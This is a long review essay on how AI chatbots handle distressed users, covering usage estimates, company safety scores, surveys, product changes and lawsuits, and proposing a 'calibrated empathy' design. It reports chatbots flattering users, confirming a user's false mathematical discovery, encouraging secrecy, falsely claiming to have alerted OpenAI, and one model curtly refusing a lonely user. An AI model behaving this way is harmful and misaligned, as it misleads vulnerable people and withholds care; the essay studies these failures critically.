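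*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which chatbots would act like teachers, religious leaders and others who have learned to recognise a crisis, ask about it directly and help the person find support they can accept. For example, a chatbot might help someone rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also say that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. Developers would submit to independent audits, and those who met the standard could receive some protection from liability.

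Seven of the paper's authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of its preparation, and Microsoft would benefit from such protection. Two others work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide-prevention training. The proposal is more demanding than general protection would be, but its value would depend on what the auditors measured. If they checked only for a crisis referral in the first reply, all 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested would probably pass, including the one that almost never mentioned outside help again after a single refusal.

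## Records of real use: logs, surveys, case reports and product changes

Only records of real use can show how many distressed people confide in chatbots, and how they react when a developer changes a chatbot they have grown used to. But a company studying real conversations has to infer from the text how much danger a user is in, whereas researchers who script a suicidal user decide that in advance. Most of the company's users are also asking about something else.

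### How many distressed people use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

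These small percentages represent a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) points out that, on that count, more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. The same calculation gives about 630,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures are rough because they apply rates from October 2025 to a later user count.

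Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. A company that simply counted the flags would report a rate of 0.16% instead of the true 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably.

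The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, because they include both people who were suicidal long before opening the app and people who got worse during the conversation, without distinguishing between them.

### What OpenAI says it improved

OpenAI published these estimates along with results for its October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. It compared the new version mainly with the version of GPT-5 from August 15, though the clinicians it recruited compared the new version with GPT-4o:

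| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that passed an automated test, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

An undesired reply is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. OpenAI didn't say how common such replies had been in real use, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

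The rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI builds its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a new model would tend to score higher even if it were no better overall. The scores also depend on the version of the test. In October, OpenAI gave the August model 51% for emotional reliance, but a month later, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed 69% for what appears to be the same model.

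The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so they disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable roughly a quarter of the time. Some of their agreement would have occurred by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians approved about half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A model that follows OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time may therefore still give many replies that a competent clinician would reject.

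The August model, which many users had found cold, failed half of the difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI changed how the model responds without making it colder. In one example of the new behaviour, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations easier.

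That reply is warm and sets a clear limit, but it also includes the line "I can be here anytime you want". Anthropic would probably object to that line. In its tests of conversations about disordered eating, the company counted it as progress that a newer Claude model promised unconditional availability less often.

### Scores for newer models

Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing safety tests, when they release a model. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers tests in which simulated users hold long conversations and react to what the model writes. In the self-harm conversations, 96.7% of replies from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in August. The share of replies that broke the policies therefore tripled, although the older GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than either.

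OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been more difficult than real ones. The trial may also have been too small to detect rare failures, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in earlier trials of the same kind.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. It improved on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and on emotional reliance among under-18s, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits than for adults. A month later, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The chatbot had failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens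 an unacceptable risk*. The two results could both be correct, because the model could improve by OpenAI's standards without meeting those of Common Sense Media.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation), and in 94% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. The margins of error were 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Other companies that build apps on the model have to write their own instructions, and their users may get results closer to the 60%.

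The model's main weakness was validating the wrong things. It sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which implicitly validated it as a way of coping. It also validated users' fears about seeking help and slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The same replies discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people.

Claude validated self-harm as well as distress, when validating the distress alone would have been harmless. In response, Anthropic instructed Claude not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does. This narrow restriction partly fixed the problem without restricting Claude's other empathic responses.

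### How loneliness can look like harm

Companies' tests end with the conversation, so researchers have to survey users to find out how they are doing months later. The results are hard to interpret because people who confide in chatbots differ from other people to begin with. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share is almost half.

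This difference alone can make a harmless chatbot look harmful. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion chatbot, compared with a tenth of the others, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of its 180 users, 100 (56%) would be lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 non-users. In a single survey, users would be more than four times as likely as non-users to be lonely.

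Surveying the same people twice helps, because researchers can compare users who started out equally well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far the chatbots had become part of people's daily lives, how much people used them for companionship and how much they disclosed. For each measure, they fitted a model of this form:

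later wellbeing = a × earlier wellbeing + b × later chatbot use + c × earlier chatbot use + other factors + error

The coefficient c shows whether earlier use predicts later wellbeing among people with the same earlier wellbeing and the same later use. It was about −0.03 and not statistically significant for any of the three measures.

The significant result was indirect. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did so a year later tended to have lower wellbeing. The indirect effect of intensity was −0.03, meaning the model would predict that a person who started one standard deviation above another in intensity had wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use. An effect that small would be hard to notice in any individual.

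The indirect route also depends on b, which relates chatbot use to wellbeing in the same survey. Suppose someone's marriage ends between the two surveys. They feel worse, spend more evenings with a chatbot and report both at the second survey. Even after adjusting for how happy they were a year earlier, the chatbot would wrongly appear to have made them unhappy.

Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots reduce wellbeing by reducing the time users spend with other people. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced contact or whether people who already had less contact used chatbots more. Their wellbeing scale also includes loneliness,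 belonging and social support, which would be closely related to in-person contact even among people who didn't use chatbots.

Taken at face value, their estimates for intensity of use suggest that reduced contact explains about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The effect through contact is −0.02, and the remaining effect is −0.06. The remaining effect narrowly misses statistical significance, but that does not show it is zero.

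Nearly 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing users, who may include both people who flourished and people who became seriously dependent.

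In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who use AI socially into five groups by how close they felt to their AI companion, how useful they found it and how far they thought it had feelings. The closest group was the least lonely, at 2.63 on a seven-point scale, and the most detached group was the loneliest, at 4.05. However, group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the closest group contained only about 30 people.

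Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how far the AI made people feel connected and cared for. The researchers had partly defined the groups by how connected people felt to their AI, so some association was expected. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether closeness relieved loneliness or whether less lonely people formed easier relationships with their chatbots.

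Even the closest group averaged slightly below the midpoint when asked whether their companion could feel or be conscious, so reminding users that they are talking to a machine may do little to weaken the bond. Three-quarters of the participants had chosen a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, so rules that cover only dedicated companion apps could miss most such relationships.

### What users say they would lose

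Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters. Some had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it, while others didn't want to burden their friends. For most, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable.

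These users valued being able to talk immediately and without judgement, but several complained about flattery and about questions that kept the conversation going. One told the chatbot to stop asking questions, but it still sent the last message. Another said the questions made her "spiral worse", until a human therapist helped her resolve the matter. One man who regularly talked to his chatbot for hours noticed something like withdrawal when he cut back.

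These interviews can't show how common such experiences are, and they include only people who already used chatbots for support. They suggest that some users would welcome a chatbot that agreed less and let them leave more easily. None of those complaints was about being listened to, and a restriction that also stopped the chatbot from listening would leave some of these users with nobody to talk to at that hour.

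### When a developer changes a chatbot people know

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone at once, users don't choose whether to receive the change. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because it partly avoids the problem of lonely people selecting themselves. But the major changes so far have altered several things together:

| Change | Effect on the chatbot's manner | What users lost |
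|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Refused erotic role-play | A partner some had known for years |
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Less flattering | An update only a few days old |
| Launch of GPT-5, August 2025 | Cooler, according to many users | GPT-4o, until OpenAI restored it for paying users |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | More conversational | The previous default model |
| Retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Depended on which model the user switched to | GPT-4o, this time permanently |

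OpenAI's rollback of its April 2025 update is the best example of a developer making a chatbot less agreeable without taking away something familiar. Users had complained of excessive validation and had little time to grow attached to the new version. Vecchione and colleagues note that OpenAI later acknowledged it had not considered the problem a serious enough safety concern to stop the launch. The episode shows that many users will object to a chatbot that flatters them too obviously, but the update was withdrawn too soon to show much about how it affected their wellbeing.

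When GPT-5 launched, by contrast, users lost a familiar model and got a less warm one on the same day. Their protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back within days. People could have been upset by the new tone, by the loss of a companion or by having no say in the matter, and researchers can't separate these causes using complaints on social media. The complaints also came from the people who cared most, and hundreds of millions of others may have noticed nothing or preferred the change.

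With GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI changed the tone in the other direction, making the model more conversational. It passed 94.5% of tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 98.6% for the October version of GPT-5, and 88.3% of those involving psychosis or mania, compared with 94.4%. The failure rate therefore roughly quadrupled in the first case and doubled in the second, which fits the worry that a friendlier model sets weaker limits. However, the August version of GPT-5 had passed only 68.8% and 25.1% of the same tests, so specific training on distress seems to have made far more difference than tone.

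Early measurements in real use were less clear. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but it had low confidence in both results. The company measured the model's replies, so neither result shows whether users became more dependent.

Evidence of distress comes mainly from companion users. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and others suggesting that when a companion app changes, users may feel that the chatbot is no longer the one they knew, react with something like grief and report lower wellbeing. That was a common complaint after the Replika change, when chatbots that had played a romantic partner began to reject users.

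One of the 18 people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had spent months building a romantic companion on GPT-4o. He said that OpenAI's changes had "lobotomized" her, and that she had begun to answer, "Well, we can't talk about that right now". When he tried to recreate her on another platform, he got "a xerox of a Xerox". He could presumably have found an equally affectionate chatbot elsewhere, so he apparently missed this particular companion and their history as well as her warmth.

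In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants with a cooler chatbot had it from the start, so they did not lose a warmer one. After a month, their emotional health was the same as that of people with a friendlier chatbot. Much of the distress after a product change therefore probably comes from the loss, although few of Kirk's participants would have been as attached as a devoted Replika user.

This makes the grief hard to interpret as evidence for or against restriction. Opponents can argue that restriction hurt people who were managing well. Supporters can argue that nobody would grieve over a software update if the product hadn't encouraged such a strong attachment. Both may be right about different users, since the same limit can protect a new user and cause grief for someone who has used the app for two years.

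### Three users and what may have gone wrong

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry, according to NPR. Rottenberg had told Harry about her suicidal thoughts but had hidden how serious they were from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

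Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If so, the main failures were secrecy and missed escalation, since the danger was evident in the conversation but the chatbot had no way to alert anyone. It is less certain that a cooler chatbot would have helped, because Rottenberg might have turned to a person instead or told nobody at all. Several of Vecchione's participants confided in chatbots because a chatbot wouldn't judge them or grow tired of them, and that appeal doesn't depend on a warm tone.

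Escalation might also stop users from confiding if they expect to be referred. In *Helping people when they need it most*, written after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats against others to the police, but did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. In February 2026, it announced a compromise that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. This could help someone who agrees to it while well, but not someone determined to hide their distress.

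Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged many of his messages but no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* summarises this response without naming Raine.

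The two accounts are compatible in one respect, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still give harmful replies. If the allegations are correct, the chatbot's failures included agreeing with him, giving him dangerous information, encouraging secrecy and failing to escalate. Empathy may have made him more willing to keep talking, but a rule about tone would not have directly addressed any of these failures.

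Over about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked many times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it was. When he later tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had alerted OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm.

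The chatbot's agreement was the central problem here. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes other users whose delusions also grew as chatbots affirmed or encouraged their ideas. A chatbot could have warmly told Brooks that his excitement made sense but his mathematics did not. If it had confirmed his discovery, a cold chatbot might have been just as persuasive as a warm one, since a neutral tone did not make flattery less convincing in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

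All three people were using ChatGPT in the first half of 2025 or earlier, before the October update. Their cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they happen now. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases into one proceeding in California, and it asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often omit relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but the point is fair, because a complaint presents what one side selected from a conversation that may run to thousands of messages.

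Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot helped. Someone who felt suicidal, talked to ChatGPT and then phoned a friend has no reason to sue and seldom makes the news. Such people may exist, since 30 Replika users said that it had helped them avoid suicide.

Even a complete list of suicides among users would not show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the same rate, about 81,000 would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it beforehand. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, about 800 more or fewer users would die each year, and reading the conversations of those who died would not show which had happened.

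## What calibrated empathy would consist of

Calibrated empathy means adjusting the kind and amount of empathic behaviour to what the user has disclosed, how much danger they are in and how they have used the chatbot before. It is more specific than a rule about tone alone, which would probably not have fixed the failures in the Rottenberg, Raine and Brooks cases. Some critics would reject calibrated empathy because they think a machine shouldn't express empathy at all.

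### The case against empathic machines

In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue that empathetic wording leads people to treat a system as if it were human. They also argue that empathy requires identifying an emotion and sharing it, and that AI systems can do neither.

Curry and Cercas Curry's most original argument would apply even to a system that read emotions perfectly. Emotions tell people what they value and push them to act. An employee who is angry that her boss passed someone over because of gender has noticed an injustice, and her anger may lead her to complain. A chatbot that calms her down could leave the injustice in place. A friend deciding whether to calm her or encourage her anger would consider her character, such as whether she rarely stands up for herself, and would be responsible for a wrong decision. Curry and Cercas Curry think a chatbot can't make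 that judgement or be held accountable for it.

This objection is strong against automatic comfort but weaker against validation, because telling the employee that her anger makes sense doesn't take the anger away. A neutral manner doesn't avoid the problem either. Telling the woman whose sister has gone silent that people miss messages for many reasons is practical, but it is also an attempt to calm her. Curry and Cercas Curry concede that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy and educational chatbots.

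*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the honesty objection in terms of professional ethics. In the study, by researchers at Brown University and two clinical institutions, seven trained peer counsellors spent 18 months instructing language models to act as therapists and tried them out on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers listed 15 ethical violations, including "deceptive empathy", which covers phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand", on the grounds that a model has "no self to reference". The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is.

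Taken literally, a rule against referring to a self would exclude honest statements such as "I'm an AI and I can't phone anyone for you". The practitioners also objected to coldness. When a simulated client said they felt lonely and depressed, one model replied that it was unable to help and suggested talking to someone else. A psychologist called this a further rejection of someone who already felt rejected, and wanted the chatbot to give a crisis number "with empathy and compassion" and explain its limits. So at least some of these practitioners wanted the chatbot to behave empathically without pretending to be a human helper.

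Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's relationships with computers, argues more broadly in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that a program has "no standing to talk about fear, love, or loss" because it has never been a child and doesn't fear illness or death. She calls its replies "pretend empathy" and worries that people will gradually come to see empathy as something a program can provide. O'Driscoll and Dechant go further in *Processed Empathy* (2026) and argue that an entity that cannot die cannot care.

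Even if that is true, a reply could still help. A book about bereavement can't die either, but it may describe grief well enough to comfort a reader. Turkle's prediction that people's idea of empathy will change is more worrying, because a user could benefit from a chatbot every evening and still come to expect too little, or too much, from friends. A four-week trial is too short to test that prediction.

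The best-known defence is *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. They set aside whether a machine can have empathy and ask what its expressions of empathy do for the person receiving them. They argue that a chatbot doesn't get tired, that people confide in it more readily because they are less afraid of being judged, and that it doesn't favour its own group. One of the co-authors, Paul Bloom, also wrote the book against empathy that Curry and Cercas Curry cite.

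Their evidence for impartiality was their own informal testing of ChatGPT. Iftikhar and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found less empathy in models' replies to Black users than in those to any other group, so developers need to check for impartiality.

Inzlicht and colleagues also qualify their defence of empathic AI. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy it without telling users what it is. They accept that people who get used to tireless empathy may find their friends' more limited empathy disappointing, and that unconditional empathy could encourage someone to exploit the people close to them. Both they and the critics therefore object to a chatbot that conceals what it is or comforts people indiscriminately. The two sides disagree about whether a chatbot's empathy is worth having without those faults.

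### Whether "that sounds exhausting" is deceptive

A chatbot can acknowledge a user's distress without claiming to feel it. If someone has slept three hours a night for a week, "That sounds exhausting" is a correct judgement of what they have described, whether it comes from a friend, a stranger or a program. "I feel your pain", by contrast, is true only if the speaker feels something. Rubin and Arnon make a similar distinction in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024). They expect AI to become good at recognising emotions, but they regard any claim to share one as untruthful, however well the model words it.

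A true sentence can still give a false impression. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers separately varied how much understanding and how much feeling a chatbot's replies expressed. When the replies expressed minimal feeling, raising understanding from minimal to medium made people perceive more feeling, though the highest level of understanding had no significant effect. This suggests that some users will read "that sounds exhausting" and imagine a listener who feels for them.

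That is a reason to correct the impression when it matters, for instance when a user says the chatbot is the only one who truly loves them, but it doesn't make the sentence a lie. If every true remark that encouraged anthropomorphism counted as deception, a chatbot could hardly show that it had understood anything.

Other phrases are harder to classify. "I'm sorry to hear that" is so conventional that few readers would take it as a report of sorrow. Users have to take "I understand" on trust, whereas a paraphrase lets them check whether the chatbot has understood. "I'm here for you" is a promise, which raises a separate question of honesty.

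*Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) examines such promises by comparing warm and neutral replies that GPT-5.2 produced for three invented situations. In one, a user who hasn't slept for days and thinks everyone would be better off without them asks the chatbot to stay. The warm reply includes "I can stay with you in this conversation", which may keep the user talking but could also lead them to expect company that the chatbot can't provide after the session. Branch and Covaci conclude that the danger depends on the gap between the role a reply implies and what the system can do. They didn't test the replies on users, but the principle is useful because a developer can check a promise against what the product can do.

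The experiments with AI labels suggested that a developer might lose little by removing claims of feeling, and other studies are broadly consistent with this. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed results for chatbots that talk about themselves. In some studies users shared deeper thoughts in return, while in others even deep disclosure by the chatbot did not create intimacy. In *CompanionSim* (2026), in which people judged simulated conversations, claiming a personal relationship and invalidating the user both reduced trust in a chatbot. This suggests that removing such claims while keeping validation is safer than removing both.

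### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

The reminders that New York and California require are one answer to the honesty objection. Turkle doubts that a disclaimer can compete with a product that otherwise behaves like a person. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) reports that public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders could also do harm.

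Sahandi and Banks's survey suggested that knowing a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell their classmates. Reminding them that it's a machine might therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to strengthen attachment. The reminder could also deepen the sadness of someone who has no other source of support.

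Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most that reminders could make a suicidal user want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in their last message before dying. A single case can't show that reminders have this effect, and their paper is an opinion piece. But a scheduled reminder is of little use to someone who is disclosing suicidal thoughts, so the possible harm is reason enough to delay it.

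The experimental evidence is indirect. In *CompanionSim*, statements that the chatbot was an AI made American participants like it less and reduced their cognitive trust (roughly, confidence in its competence). *CompanionSim* does not list affective trust, the more emotional kind, among the significant effects. A reminder might therefore make people doubt a chatbot's advice without weakening the bond that worries lawmakers. However, these participants only read simulated conversations and had not formed a bond with the chatbot.

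*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the theory behind reminders more directly. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games. According to De Freitas, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships. Among Replika users, those who wanted more social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

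The trial doesn't show whether reminders could weaken those effects by reducing anthropomorphism. It didn't vary reminders, so it can't show that they reduce anthropomorphism. It also didn't assign people to anthropomorphise, and those who did already wanted more connection than the others, so anthropomorphism may not have caused the effects.

Lonely users have the most to gain or lose. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was most strongly linked to higher wellbeing among the loneliest. It also cites research that links intensive use and weak human support to lower wellbeing. Only a trial that assigns reminders at random could show whether they protect or harm these users.

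A reminder matters most when it gives the user new information. In another situation Branch and Covaci describe, a user with cognitive decline tells the chatbot that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come over. Branch and Covaci worry that such a user may take in the warmth and miss the correction, so they favour a plain statement that the chatbot is not the daughter and can't come. For most users, a reasonable policy would be to say at the start what the system is, answer honestly whenever they ask, and correct any sign of confusion. That policy rests on judgement, but its reminders depend less on elapsed time than notices sent every three hours.

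### What went wrong in the MATE studies

A chatbot can be honest and still respond badly. *MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how empathy goes wrong over a whole conversation. Young Korean adults discussed 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o in three stages of about 15 minutes each. The chatbot also answered the questions, disclosing things about itself throughout. After each stage, participants rated how close they felt to it.

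The researchers also varied the chatbot's personality. Participants completed a questionnaire about their traits and values, and the chatbot then played a character similar to them, opposite to them or neutral.

In the first study, 29 people received GPT-4o's ordinary replies. Many of these sounded empathic but ignored what the person had said. One participant described becoming depressed while stuck at home during the pandemic, and then another difficult period. The chatbot replied that they had had "quite a range of experiences", said it was glad they were enjoying their club activities, and asked to move on to the next question. Another participant complained that it picked out keywords and returned generic statements of empathy. One such reply might seem kind, but participants noticed the formula when it was repeated.

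In the second study, with 53 new participants, the model criticised and rewrote each reply before showing it. Hong and colleagues told it to sound more casual and to offer empathy only when the user's concern fitted the character it was playing, which they hoped would prevent indiscriminate agreement. The replies sounded more natural, but participants now complained about too much encouragement, and one called the chatbot "almost too inhumanly positive".

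| | Ordinary replies | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness after the first stage (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 2.87 |
| Frequency of agreement words, similar character | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Frequency of agreement words, opposite character | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| People with a similar character who found it too positive or agreeable | 1 of 13 | 10 of 16 |

The early advantage in closeness was no longer significant by the third stage. A developer who tested only the first 15 minutes would have judged the rewriting a success.

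Hong and colleagues suggest that the instruction backfired because a character similar to the user has more occasions to empathise. They note that agreement words increased by 98% with similar characters and 25% with opposite ones. But similar characters started lower and both kinds ended at the same level, 0.20, so the number of agreement words can't explain why the complaints were concentrated among people with a similar character. Perhaps agreement seems less sincere when it comes from something designed to resemble the user.

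The two studies recruited separate groups, and the rewriting instruction changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which change caused the complaints. Still, a chatbot's tone became more natural while it agreed more, so improving one doesn't automatically improve the other. Hong and colleagues recommend monitoring tone, agreement and specificity separately. Developers would also have to look at whole conversations, since an automated score for the empathy of individual replies did not distinguish the 20 people who had found the chatbot hollow or excessive from 9 who had not. With groups that small, though, the score could have missed a difference unless it was large.

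### Six parts that a developer can adjust separately

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), psychologist Mark Davis asks what people mean when they say that AI provides empathy. They could mean that its message shows understanding or that it shows compassion, and he wants researchers to specify which. A chatbot specification needs the same precision. The table below divides a reply into six parts, and its last column gives the kind of support behind each setting.

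| Part of the reply | What should increase it | What should reduce it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate understanding | A specific disclosure, or a correction from the user | Little information, which calls for a question instead of a guess | Indirect evidence from therapy and small chatbot studies |
| Validation of feeling | Pain, fear or shame that the user has expressed | Repetition of the same comfort | Indirect evidence, but the amount is a judgement |
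| Agreement with a belief | Good independent grounds for the belief | Delusional content, or one side of a dispute | Experiments on sycophancy |
| Claims of inner feeling | Nothing | Absent by default for everyone, and without exception for minors | Honesty, plus experiments on attachment |
| Invitation to continue or return | Acute risk, for the present conversation only | Long or heavy use, reassurance-seeking, youth | Mostly judgement |
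| Referral to people | Acute risk, delusional content, growing isolation | Ordinary sadness with support already in place | Clinical practice for crises, judgement elsewhere |

**Understanding** should be only as detailed as what the user has disclosed. If a user writes only "rough day", a chatbot that replied with an elaborate reflection would be inventing details. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people preferred a support chatbot that responded to what they had told it over one that gave generic replies. They judged generic replies more harshly when the chatbot had been presented as an expert. This fits the three-step sequence in human therapy, since a user can only correct a reply that contains something specific.

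Validation can be hard to distinguish from agreement in a conversation, even though the two are easy to define separately. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a simulated client who felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot acknowledged the pain of "the feeling that your father might wish you'd not been born" and called it a heavy burden to bear alone. This response fits the definition of validating a feeling, but all three psychologists thought it reinforced her belief because the chatbot went no further.

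When a belief is doubtful, the chatbot should follow the validation with a response that leaves the belief open, such as a question about what her father had said or done. It should do the same with delusional content, where it can also ask about sleep or safety and needn't argue about every detail.

Careless agreement can be more dangerous when a chatbot understands the user well. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) explain therapy partly through "epistemic trust", a willingness to learn from someone who seems reliable. In their account, people who feel understood become less guarded, which lets them take in a new view of themselves. Yirmiya and Fonagy warn that artificial understanding may make some vulnerable people too credulous. This is theory, but if they are right, a chatbot that has just described a user's fear accurately has more influence over what that user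 believes next.

**Claims of feeling** are the only part of an empathic response that a chatbot never has reason to increase. Explicitly fictional role-play with an adult user is an exception, because the user has asked for a character. But someone in distress may stop treating the character as fiction, so the chatbot should be able to step out of the role.

A crisis justifies **invitations** such as "We can keep talking while you call", which helps someone get through the next few minutes. It does not justify "come back tomorrow night", which encourages a habit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which offers design guidance on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that the chatbots let users leave without guilt and never express jealousy or distress when they do. There is no obvious reason to give adults less protection from guilt.

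**Referral** should be immediate in a crisis. For ordinary sadness, it can mean asking who else knows how the user feels, since a therapist's number may not be what they need.

Repeated reassurance-seeking affects several parts of calibrated empathy at once. O'Driscoll and Dechant describe a loop in which an anxious or lonely person turns to a chatbot, feels better and becomes more likely to do it again. This relief may prevent the person from learning to tolerate uncertainty. Therapists treat compulsive hand-washing partly by stopping the client from washing, because washing briefly relieves the fear but keeps the compulsion going. Asking a chatbot the same question every night could work similarly.

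O'Driscoll and Dechant offer an argument but no data, so reducing reassurance on the tenth night is a clinical judgement. Reducing it would also be wrong for someone who comes back because something new has happened.

Long use is a reason for a chatbot to mention other people more often, but not to sound colder. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who told her AI companion that she missed the poems and gifts it used to send. A chatbot that became more distant with each month of use could cause the same grief as a product update, especially among its most dependent users. It is kinder to keep the chatbot's warmth steady from the start and adjust its reassurance and invitations instead.

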